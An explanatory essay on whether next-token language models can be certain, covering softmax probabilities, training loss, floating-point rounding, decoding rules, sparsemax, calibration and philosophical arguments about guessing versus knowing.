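# Can a next-token language model be certain of anything? Probability, truth and questions with known answers

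## What is the argument that a next-token model can never be certain?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these probabilities to write their answers one small piece at a time. Some writers argue that a system that works only with likelihoods can hold any claim only as more or less probable. On this view, when a chatbot names Paris as the capital of France, it is making a likely guess that happens to be right.

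The conclusion is most surprising for questions with known answers, meaning questions that a record, an observation, a calculation or a proof has already settled. Few people would object to a model that treats next month's weather as a matter of probability, but it is stranger to suppose that the model treats the capital of France or the sum of 2 and 2 the same way.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of France?" Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, show that the chatbot's software first adds an instruction the user never sees, such as to answer concisely and correctly, and a marker that opens the user's turn. The software then splits the whole text into tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model takes in and produces. English tokens are mostly about a word long, but a 12-word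 German title in the textbook breaks into 27 tokens.

The model is a large neural network that takes the sequence of tokens and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive probabilities that sum to 1. A token probability is the probability the model gives to a particular next token.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, printed these numbers for a close relative of the question, the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is". They used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from the company Meta. Its six most probable next tokens were:

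| Next token | Logit | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 17.88 | 0.4981 |
| a | 16.91 | 0.1891 |
| known | 15.70 | 0.0568 |
| the | 15.42 | 0.0428 |
| home | 15.16 | 0.0331 |
| located | 14.59 | 0.0187 |

The table's alternatives to "Paris" are other ways to continue the sentence (the capital of France is *a* beautiful city, is *known* for its museums). None of the thirteen tokens that Ding and colleagues list is another city, so the table doesn't show that the model is undecided about the capital. In *Generating text*, a chapter of a tutorial on building language models, Silberstein gave the same words to a 20-layer model, which assigned about 98% to "Paris". The top five tokens together got just over 99%, and 65,531 others shared the rest. The tutorial model gave "Paris" about twice the probability that Meta's did, but it would be odd to conclude that it is twice as sure Paris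 is the capital.

The software that runs the model then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before softmax, the software can divide the logits by a setting called temperature, and a high temperature flattens the distribution. At temperature 5, the same LLaMA model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.0003, although "Paris" is still the most probable token and nothing the model learned in training has changed.

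The system adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model produces an end marker. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" probably comes first, and "Darwin" then becomes the likely next token. A University of Southern California teaching exercise (2026) has students try the France prompt and describes the output as a distribution over candidates, "not a decision". That is true of the network, but the complete system does decide, and if it always takes the top token, both models above continue with "Paris" every time.

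### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are random too. The training program shows it a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, changes the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, and moves on to more text. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The model isn't given a list of facts, but a network that has learned some arithmetic will do better at continuing "The square root of 4 is", and Jurafsky and Martin's textbook holds that models acquire knowledge of the world, as well as of language, from predicting tokens alone.

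Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a passage continues with "Paris", the loss (using natural logarithms) is about 0.02 for a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.98, 0.69 for one that gave it 0.5, and 4.6 for one that gave it 0.01. Over a great deal of text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. If 70 of every 100 passages with the same opening continue with "Paris", the best probability to give it is 0.7. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, call this task distribution estimation. The loss depends on which token came next and not on whether the text is true, so if the passage had continued with "Lyon", training would have raised the probability of "Lyon".

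Post-training is further training on instructions, human preferences or checked answers. Developers usually begin with example responses to instructions and keep the cross-entropy loss, so the model imitates helpful answers instead of text in general. Then they often switch to rewards. The model produces whole responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. As Wagner and Abend point out, a model would get the highest reward by putting all its probability on the best response, and in practice developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. So the token probabilities of a finished chatbot are no longer plain estimates of how text on the web continues.

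Whether people should rely on a model's probabilities depends on its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows, with the fifth premise as its conclusion.

1. Training teaches a language model to predict likely continuations of text.
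2. So what the model holds about any claim is only a probability of text.
3. That probability never reaches 1.
4. Knowing a settled fact takes certainty, and certainty comes from observation or proof.
5. So even the model's correct answers to settled questions are likely guesses.

Premise 1 is accurate for pretraining but needs a qualification for the chatbots people use, because their training can reward a response for being correct. The writers who make the argument rely on different premises, and Lisikh, discussed below, comes closest to accepting the whole argument.

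Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of the argument in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a survey written mostly by researchers at DeepMind. They warned that the likelihood of a sentence does not reliably show whether it is correct, partly because training text includes fiction, jokes and errors. But they expected even a model trained only on true sentences to produce some false ones. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", because it must recombine its training text to write anything new. They concluded that making models larger would not fully solve this. Their point supports a modest reading of premise 2, on which likelihood is an unreliable guide to truth in general but could still be an excellent guide on particular topics, such as capital cities.

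Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, defend a much stronger reading. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry learned probabilities. They argue that true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution, with "no internal symmetry break" between them. On this view, a true output occurs when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when something outside the model constrains it. Larger models are not essentially different, because scale "sharpens likelihood, not validity". Quattrociocchi gives a popular version of the argument in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, arguing that a model cannot tell when it is making something up because it cannot represent truth to begin with.

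The random-walk picture fairly describes the step that draws a token, but it is a poor basis for a claim about what the network contains, because it treats the distribution as given and leaves out the computation that produced it. If that computation handles true and false statements differently, the difference arises before a token is drawn. The *Scientific American* article does report an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached verdicts similar to the people's, but their written justifications drew on patterns of language, while people drew on outside facts and experience. This is direct evidence about the justifications, but only indirect evidence about how the models arrived at the ratings.

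In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), the philosopher Jakub Mácha gives a reason why the network might contain only text statistics. Mácha separates two problems. The "truth source problem" is that training data do not come with reliable labels for what is true, and some myths, such as the one that people use 10% of their brains, appear more often than their corrections. The "truth representation problem" is that truth belongs to propositions, the things that sentences claim, whereas a model represents meaning at the level of tokens. On this account, a model trained only on true sentences would still have no way to represent that they are true. Mácha takes the idea from a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that nothing inside these networks corresponds to the proposition that the capital of France is Paris.

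As evidence, Mácha cites an experiment in which De Cao and colleagues edited a model to give the right capital for Namibia, and the model's probability of "Moscow" for the capital of Russia went down. Mácha infers that the network has no dedicated place for a fact. The result does suggest that facts share storage in the network and interfere with each other, but it doesn't establish that the network stores no facts.

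The technology analyst Gleb Lisikh gives the plainest defence of premises 4 and 5. In *The Hollow Heart of AI*, Lisikh (2025) describes two "bulletproof" ways to know that something is true: sound deduction, where true premises and valid logic guarantee the conclusion, and direct observation, as when someone touches a stove and finds that it is hot. Lisikh argues that a model can do neither. It completes "capital of Belgium" with "is Brussels" because those words appeared together millions of times in its training text, and when its output is true, it is true "unknowingly and by coincidence". Calculators and web search help, but Lisikh regards them as attachments that leave the model itself unchanged. In a shorter newspaper version, Lisikh argues that a conclusion deserves trust only if someone reached it by deduction or by checking the world.

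None of these critics expects a model to get the capital of France wrong. The dispute is over whether a reliable answer counts as certain. Lisikh accepts that people can trust models for common information, but sees a large difference between trusting an answer and guaranteeing it. Mácha grants that the most probable next token after "The capital of France is" is also the correct one, but sets the case aside as too easy because the sentence occurs word for word in the training data. In the blog essay *Truth and AI*, Hargadon (2026) says that truth enters training only "sideways", to the extent that true statements are also common and consistent, and concludes that models are reliable on settled questions and shaky on contested ones.

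### The case against calling it guesswork

Scott Alexander agrees that language models guess but disputes what critics conclude from this. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), he compares a model that invents an answer to a student who has no idea who invented the cotton gin and writes "Thomas Edison", because a small chance of a mark is better than none. Training rewards correct guesses, so the model always guesses, and developers then use post-training to reduce this to a tolerable level. A false answer is therefore not evidence of blind pattern-matching. Alexander adds that when researchers look inside a model that is fabricating, they find activity in features related to deception, which he takes to mean that the model knows it is unlikely to be right.

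If that finding holds up, it is direct evidence against the claim that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. The evidence is weak so far, because "deception" is the researchers' name for a pattern of activity that may track something else. The student analogy also doesn't quite fit pretraining. A student can leave a question blank, but a model in pretraining has to distribute all its probability among tokens, and any probability it gives to wrong tokens leaves less for the right one and raises its loss.

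In the essay, Alexander also uses "guess" for every prediction a model makes, including the good ones. In that sense "Paris" is a guess, and premise 5 is true but adds little to premise 1. In the ordinary sense, a guess is an answer from someone who lacks the information, like the student's "Thomas Edison". Premise 5 is alarming only if "guess" has the ordinary sense, and the mechanics of prediction don't show that "Paris" and "Thomas Edison" are both guesses of that kind.

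### Four meanings of "certain"

"Certain" causes more trouble than "guess", because it has at least four meanings that bear on the argument.

Certainty can mean a *probability of exactly 1*. This might be the probability of a token, or a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1.

The word "certain" can describe a claim that someone *treats as settled*, relying on it in reasoning and action and no longer checking it. For example, a person who books a train to Paris to visit the French parliament does not first consider whether it might be in Lyon.

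A claim has *empirical certainty* when observation supports it so well that no practical doubt remains, though it is still open to revision in principle. This certainty depends on the evidence for the claim, not on who repeats it or how confidently.

Finally, a claim has a *proof* when it follows by valid steps from accepted premises, as 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the rules of arithmetic.

In premise 3, certainty means that a token has probability 1. In premise 4, it means empirical certainty or proof, the two things Lisikh's methods provide. Under premise 5, the model has at best a guess at the answer, which seems to mean that it doesn't treat the answer as settled. The conclusion follows only if certainty means the same thing throughout, so each meaning is worth trying in turn.

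With probability 1 throughout, premise 4 becomes the claim that knowing the capital of France takes a probability of exactly 1. Observation doesn't supply that. Touching a stove leaves some tiny room for error, so one of the two methods that premise 4 recommends would fail its own test, for people as much as for models. (Philosophers disagree about whether certainty requires probability 1 even in an ideal reasoner.)

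If knowing something always requires a proof, then nobody knows the capital of France, because it is a matter of law and record and can't be derived from axioms. The argument would then apply at most to mathematics. Even in mathematics, whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on the probabilities a model gave to its tokens.

If "certain" means empirically certain, premise 3 is irrelevant. The evidence that Paris is the capital of France is equally strong whether a model gives the word a probability of 0.98, 0.4981 or, at a high temperature, 0.0003. A critic can still ask whether the model's answer depends on that evidence in the right way. This seems to be Lisikh's real complaint, because the model has only other people's word for it. But nearly everyone who knows the capital of Belgium also learned it from someone else, such as a teacher or the makers of an atlas. Lisikh holds that authority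 never guarantees truth but allows that it is good enough for many purposes, including navigating by charts. If it is good enough for a person who learned about Brussels at school, the critic needs a further reason why it isn't good enough for a model that learned the same thing from text.

The remaining meaning of certainty is treating a claim as settled, and whether a model does that is an empirical question. Two models could both give "Paris" a probability of 0.98. One might output it every time, rely on it in later steps of reasoning and keep to it when a user objects, while the other might drop it at the first objection. The output probability alone therefore doesn't show whether a model treats the claim as settled.

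Quattrociocchi and colleagues defend a version of the argument that avoids the word whose meaning shifts. It doesn't need premise 3 and depends entirely on premise 2. If a model has only a probability of text about France, raising that probability to 1 would make it certain of a wording but no better placed to know a fact.

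## Can a token's probability be exactly 1?

Premise 3, that a token's probability never reaches 1, is mostly a claim about one formula, so it is easier to check than the other premises. If the model gives token i the logit zᵢ, softmax sets that token's probability to

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / [e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)],

where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and e is about 2.718. The exponential of any finite number is positive. Every token therefore gets a probability above 0, and since the probabilities sum to 1, no single token can have all of it. Martins and Astudillo treat this as a limitation of softmax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), because some applications need a function that can rule options out.

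Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the LLaMA figures for "The capital of France is", the logit for "Paris" was 0.97 higher than the logit for "a". The exponential of 0.97 is about 2.6, and "Paris" was about 2.6 times as probable as "a".

Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the top logit leads each of the other 99,999 by the same gap, g. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top token's exponential gives

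p = 1 / (1 + 99,999·e^(−g)).

| Gap g | Probability of the top token | Loss if that token comes next | Probability in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| 30 | 1 − 9.4×10⁻⁹ | 9.4×10⁻⁹ | 1 |

A gap of 10 makes the top token about 22,000 times as probable as any other token, but there are so many other tokens that their combined probability is still 82%. At a gap of 30, their combined probability is less than one in 100 million. Mathematically, it never reaches zero, however large the gap.

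### The training loss near 0 and 1

Cross-entropy loss also discourages probabilities of exactly 0. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. If a model gave a token a probability of 0 and that token came next, the average loss over the whole training text would be infinite. This penalty resembles the Bayesian rule against probabilities of 0 and 1.

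At the other extreme, if the training text always continues a certain passage with the same token, widening the gap always lowers the loss, as the table shows, but no finite gap brings it to 0. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) gives the general result that when a model can classify all its training examples correctly, cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite setting of the parameters.

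*Why Cross-Entropy Loss Can Never Reach Zero* (Dabbura, 2026) shows this with 200 points that a straight line divides into two classes. The size of the model's weights was 2.1 after 100 training steps, 4.5 after 1,000, 6.9 after 10,000 and 9.3 after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in training added about 2.4, with no sign of levelling off.

Most passages can continue in several ways, so the best probability for any one token is usually below 1, and a finite gap between logits achieves it. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every training step. As the probability of the right token nears 1, the push from the data weakens while the shrinking continues, and the two balance at a finite gap. So on text that always continues the same way, training moves the probability towards 1 without reaching it.

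### Rounding to 1

The bound fails in practice because computers store numbers with limited precision. Single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, has no value between 0.99999994 and 1. At a gap of 30, the exact probability is 1 − 9.4×10⁻⁹, and the nearest single-precision value is 1.

The rounding usually happens one step earlier, in the denominator of the softmax formula. Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all the logits so that the exponentials don't grow too large to store. The top token then contributes exactly 1 to the denominator, and the other tokens together contribute a remainder. If the remainder is small enough, the computer adds it to 1 and gets 1. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues named this error Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025).

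Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out when a probability rounds to exactly 1 in different number formats. For the 100,000-token vocabulary, their thresholds translate into a gap of about 28 in single precision and about 48 in 64-bit double precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI because it saves memory, a gap of about 17 is enough. The exact probability at that gap is only about 0.996, so bfloat16 rounds away a remainder of about 1 in 250. Rounding can also produce a probability of exactly 0, but in single precision a token must trail the leader by roughly 88 for this to happen.

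Once the probability rounds to 1, the computed loss is exactly 0 and the training program stops adjusting the right token's logit. Prieto and colleagues showed that this can end learning altogether. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112. The networks were beginning to get unseen sums right when the rounding began, and then they stopped improving. In double precision, the rounding began later, and the networks learned more before it did.

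Barron and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the remainder as a separate small number instead of adding it to 1, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. For three tokens with logits of 9, −9 and −9, standard code computes a loss of 0 for the first token, while the repaired code computes about 3×10⁻⁸. The network and its logits are the same in both cases, so the loss of 0 looks more like a rounding error than certainty.

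Barron and colleagues consider gaps this large uncommon in standard large-scale training, but Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues constantly encountered the rounding in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used reinforcement learning, which is post-training based on rewards, to improve Qwen3 models at operating apps and solving competition mathematics. In this kind of training, the adjustment to a chosen token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. When p came within about 10⁻⁷ of 1, the computer rounded 1 − p to 0, so the chosen token's logit was not adjusted, while those of all the other tokens still were.

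This affected 30–40% of tokens. Many were part of a chat's fixed format or a programming language's syntax, where only one continuation is possible. Petrenko and colleagues solved the problem by recalculating the affected values in 64 bits. They found that this made much less difference than their other numerical fixes, because the missing adjustments were tiny.

The two papers probably differ because they concern different text. Pretraining text comes from many writers and varies widely. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own output, which consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability.

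### Certain choices from uncertain distributions

A system can be certain to choose a particular token even when the model gives that token a probability below 1. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule for choosing, always takes the most probable token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose logits are 3, 2 and 0. Softmax at a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Greedy decoding in effect replaces these with 1, 0 and 0, so the system outputs the first token every time. Lowering the temperature towards 0 has the same effect in the limit, because dividing the logits by a smaller number widens the gaps between them.

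Other rules keep some randomness but cut off part of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k set to 2, LLaMA's distribution for the France sentence becomes "Paris" at 0.72 and "a" at 0.28.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. If one token reaches the threshold alone, the rule drops all the others and that token's probability becomes exactly 1. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns 0.96 to "is". Top-p sampling at 0.95 then rules out "was", although "My name was" is good English, and the paper counts this as a fault of the rule. The tutorial model that gave "Paris" 98% would also name Paris every time under this setting.

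Some of the small probabilities that these rules remove do not reflect doubt in the model. Softmax cannot assign a probability of exactly 0, so even tokens that could never come next get a small one. Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above 0, though the threshold also discards some tokens that could have occurred.

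### Output functions that allow 0 and 1

Softmax is only one way to turn logits into probabilities. Ji and colleagues describe it as the solution to an optimisation problem, the set of probabilities that maximises the average logit plus a bonus for being spread out. Without the bonus, all the probability goes to the top token, as in greedy decoding.

Softmax gives the probabilities that maximize the average logit plus a bonus for spreading probability across tokens, measured by Shannon entropy. It never gives a token a probability of 0, because entropy rises so steeply as a token's probability increases from 0 that no finite difference in logits can outweigh the gain. A bonus that rises less steeply there can allow probabilities of exactly 0.

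Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, uses a gentler bonus. It subtracts one threshold from every logit and replaces negative results with 0, with the threshold set so that the results sum to 1. Applied to LLaMA's logits for the France sentence, it gives "Paris" 0.985, "a" 0.015 and every other token exactly 0, whereas softmax gave "Paris" 0.4981. The comparison is only illustrative, because a model trained with sparsemax would have learned different logits. Sparsemax gives the top token a probability of exactly 1 when its logit leads all the others by at least 1. "Paris" leads by 0.97, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95 would raise its probability to exactly 1.

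In *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Peters and colleagues generalised the idea to a family of functions called entmax. A setting, α, selects the member of the family: 1 gives softmax, 2 gives sparsemax, and any value above 1 allows exact zeros. The formula for those values is

pᵢ = [(α − 1)zᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1)),

where τ is the threshold and the subscript + means that negative numbers become 0.

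Martins, Marinho and Martins trained language models this way in *Sparse Text Generation* (2020). They had to replace cross-entropy with another loss, because cross-entropy becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a word that occurs. The new loss reaches its minimum of 0 once the right word's logit exceeds every other by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 2 when α is 1.5. The word's probability is then exactly 1. People rated stories and conversations from these models as more engaging and coherent than text from the usual sampling methods.

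Softmax remains the standard, partly because it is fast. According to *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021), the original version of entmax has to sort the logits, which takes much longer when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers still use entmax inside the network. *EntmaxKV* (2026), for example, applies it to attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens.

Premise 3 is therefore true of softmax, a popular output function, but not of next-token prediction in general. A developer could build a next-token model that gives "Paris" a probability of exactly 1 without any rounding. But it would be strange to say that changing the output function had given the model new knowledge about France. A critic who relies on premise 3 has to explain why the tiny probability softmax leaves for other tokens matters if removing it wouldn't.

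### The same prompt on different runs

On real hardware, greedy decoding sometimes gives different outputs for the same prompt, though in theory it shouldn't. Computers round at each step, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. The processors that run language models handle several prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions.

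*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which the open model Qwen3-8B answered one prompt under five conditions, always with greedy decoding. The output was the same when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. In a batch of 8 copies, the output first differed at the 58th token.

Such changes happen only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same passages one at a time and in batches of 32, and compared its top token at 32,640 positions. In bfloat16, the top token changed at 320 positions, or about 1%. It changed at 45 positions in float16, which has finer steps than bfloat16, and at none in single precision. Running the passages one at a time again changed nothing, so batching caused the changes. In a separate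 float16 run, all 62 changes occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs of the same prompt. They ran each prompt 50 times on four models and four types of processor, changing the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

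The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax, which is steep in the middle of its range and flat at the ends. If a token's logit rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.525, but 0.98 becomes only 0.982.

For questions with known answers, rounding differences of this size won't displace an answer token with a probability of 0.98. They can change the wording around it, though, and they can change the answer itself if two answers have nearly equal probabilities.

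Operators can also remove the variation by using single precision, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation, or by using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), using such software for one request in a batch of 11 cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

### What a probability of 1 would establish

Premise 3 is correct about softmax in theory, but the computer often rounds the probability to 1, and the decoding rule can make the choice of token certain whatever the model's probabilities are. This certainty has little to do with truth. Many of the tokens whose probabilities rounded to 1 in the experiments by Petrenko and colleagues were pieces of formatting and syntax, which are neither true nor false. Minimising the loss would also push the probability of a falsehood towards 1 if the training text repeated it consistently.

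## Is a token's probability the probability that a claim is true?

According to premise 2, a model holds only a probability of text about any claim. That probability should not be read as a degree of belief, because a model can give a word 5% without being 95% sure that the sentence is false. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues explain why in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), using two sentences about lakes.

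Suppose a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" and gives "Finland" a probability of 5%. Vänern is in Sweden, so the low probability is a useful warning. Now suppose the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" 5% as well. The other 95% might go to words like "landscapes", "cities" and "people", none of which contradicts the claim that Sweden's lakes are beautiful. Every wording of that claim could get a low probability even if the model gave almost none to sentences that deny it.

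A token's probability reflects both *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the variety of acceptable text. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving a model a completed sentence followed by the same sentence unfinished. If the sentence says which country Lake Vänern is in, a model that lacks the answer should repeat the country from the completed sentence, because only one country can be right. If the completed sentence is "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", the model need not repeat "landscapes", because "lakes" is also an acceptable ending to "Sweden has beautiful".

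To check the method, the researchers compared small models with larger ones and counted a small model's uncertainty as ignorance where the larger model was almost certain. On Wikipedia text, the method scored about 0.70 for LLaMA models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using only the spread of the original probabilities scored about 0.55. The method failed for the Pythia models, which tended to repeat whatever they had read. So a model's outputs carry some information about whether it lacks a fact or merely has several good ways to continue, but a single token probability isn't enough to tell which.

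Lin, Hilton and Evans had already made the same distinction for GPT-3 in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), and their arithmetic tests show how much it can matter. One question was to name any prime number below 208. A model that split its probability evenly among the 46 correct answers would give each about 2%, although every one is right. On multiplication and division questions with a single right answer, GPT-3's (normalised) answer probabilities differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points. On questions with several right answers, the average gap was 33.7 points, and the probabilities were far too low.

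A model can also give a false claim a high probability because of the text it was trained on. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely write that a banana is yellow. Myths that appear more often than their corrections, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, can also get a high probability.

### One coin, three probabilities

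Wagner and Abend's main example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. To put numbers on it, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and that 75% of what people write about tosses of this coin says "heads". Both numbers are invented. The right probability for a model to give "heads" depends on what the probability is supposed to match:

| What the probability should match | Probability of "heads" |
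|---|---|
| What people write | 0.75 |
| How often the event happens | 0.60 |
| The best single answer | 1 |

Pretraining pushes the model toward the 0.75. That figure would equal the coin's true bias only if the text consisted entirely of accurate reports of tosses, with heads and tails reported as often as they came up. Text is rarely like this, because people leave out the obvious and write more about the unusual.

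The 1 in the last row needs more explanation. Suppose a user asks for a prediction of the next toss and the system says "heads" with probability q. It will be right with probability

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a system says "heads" with probability q, the system's chance of being right increases with q all the way to 1. Matching the coin, with q at 0.6, would make it right 52% of the time, while always saying "heads" would make it right 60% of the time. So a model optimized only for accuracy should give "heads" a probability of 1, even though it will be wrong on 40% of tosses. That probability means "heads" is the best response, and it would still be 1 if the coin landed heads 51% or 99% of the time.

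Training that rewards correct responses pushes a model in this direction. Ordinary next-token training can do so too, if the text contains predictions by people who always name the likelier outcome. Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to a factual question, the date of birth of a little-known person. If a model has weak evidence for one date and weaker evidence for all the others, it maximises its accuracy by giving that date every time. The model could then assign the date a probability near 1 even though the date is probably wrong.

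A token's probability also depends on the form of the prompt. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a pretrained model should give "are" a probability that roughly matches how often it comes next in real text. If "are" is the most common continuation and a user asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should answer "are" nearly every time. Both probabilities can be correct, even though they differ for the same word.

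The differences between these three targets are hard to notice for the capital of France. Most people who write about it name Paris, Paris is the capital, and "Paris" is the best answer, so all three targets are close to 1.

Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state one as part of its answer, which they call second-order prediction. When the probability itself is the answer, exaggerating it makes the answer less accurate. The preprint also allows for a separately trained probability estimator, but the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Express Your Doubts*, calls second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method".

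"Only" seems too strong. In Wagner and Abend's own analysis, token probabilities match event probabilities when the text comes from a reporter who sees every outcome and always reports it faithfully. Developers can also train token probabilities to match known odds, as in an experiment described below. But a chatbot meets neither condition by default, so the practical advice still applies. Following it leaves the question of whether the stated numbers are reliable, and Wagner and Abend concede that they are often poorly calibrated.

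They also argue that researchers make a "category error" when they call chatbots overconfident for having output probabilities higher than their accuracy, since nobody should have expected the two to agree. This is persuasive for models trained to give the best answer. But such a model may give an answer a probability near 1 whether it has good evidence or is only making its best guess, and then a user can't tell which from the token probability.

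### Adding up the wordings

Part of the problem with the Swedish lakes is that the model splits its probability among different sentences that say the same thing. The obvious remedy is to add them up. The *answer probability* is the total probability of all the responses that give a particular answer:

P(answer) = P(r₁) + P(r₂) + P(r₃) + …,

where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are all the complete responses that give it. The probability of each response is the product of its token probabilities, since the model has to produce the tokens one after another.

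Here is a small example with invented numbers. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model can give only six responses:

| Complete response | Probability | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 0.30 | Sydney |
| "Canberra." | 0.26 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.20 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra, not Sydney." | 0.14 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Sydney." | 0.05 | Sydney |
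| "I'm not sure." | 0.05 | None |

The answer probability of Canberra is 0.26 + 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.60, and that of Sydney is 0.35. But "Sydney" is the most probable first token, so greedy decoding would give the wrong answer.

The example also shows that a token probability means little without its context. The token "Canberra" has a probability of 0.26 at the start of the response and 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80 after "The capital is". The same model gives three different numbers (0.26, 0.80 and 0.60) that someone might report as its confidence in Canberra.

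The answer probability is the best of the three for predicting how often the system will say Canberra. In 100 random draws, it would typically do so between 55 and 65 times. But 0.60 is not the probability that Canberra is the capital. Canberra's status is a matter of record, and it would not change if the model learned to write "Canberra" more often. Nor is 0.60 necessarily the chance that the answer is right given the model's evidence, because a best response is not the same as an event probability.

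Adding up the probabilities of different wordings is also harder than it looks in the table. Software has to decide which answer each response gives, and Wagner and Abend ask what it should do with "probably heads". Lin and colleagues note that a complex claim has too many paraphrases for anyone to list. Short answers in a fixed form avoid most of these problems, which is one reason researchers like to test models on coins, dice and marbles.

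### Tests against known odds

Games of chance are also useful because everyone agrees on the event probabilities. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models unfinished sentences to complete. In one example, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the missing word is the colour of the marble he grabs. The correct probability for red is just over 50%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

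Lovering and colleagues' full test had about 200,000 problems and 12 models. Some problems involved marbles, some involved everyday situations such as lightning striking one of a group of trees, and some asked for a number drawn evenly from a range. The researchers added up the probabilities of the common spellings of each option, with and without capitals, which gave something close to an answer probability. The instruction-tuned models mostly gave the kind of answer the problems called for, and several put nearly all their probability on the listed options in the marble problems.

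The models were bad at dividing probability between the options. On the marble and everyday problems, a crude rule that always gives 70% to the larger group came closer to the true odds than any of the models. Randomly generated probabilities did too, helped by always staying between about 0.27 and 0.73.

Lovering and colleagues assume that token probabilities should match the odds in the text. On Wagner and Abend's account, GPT-4o may have made no mistake with Tommy's marbles, because red is the better guess and a good guesser would say it every time. Knowing whether the models consistently favour the likelier option helps to decide between these views.

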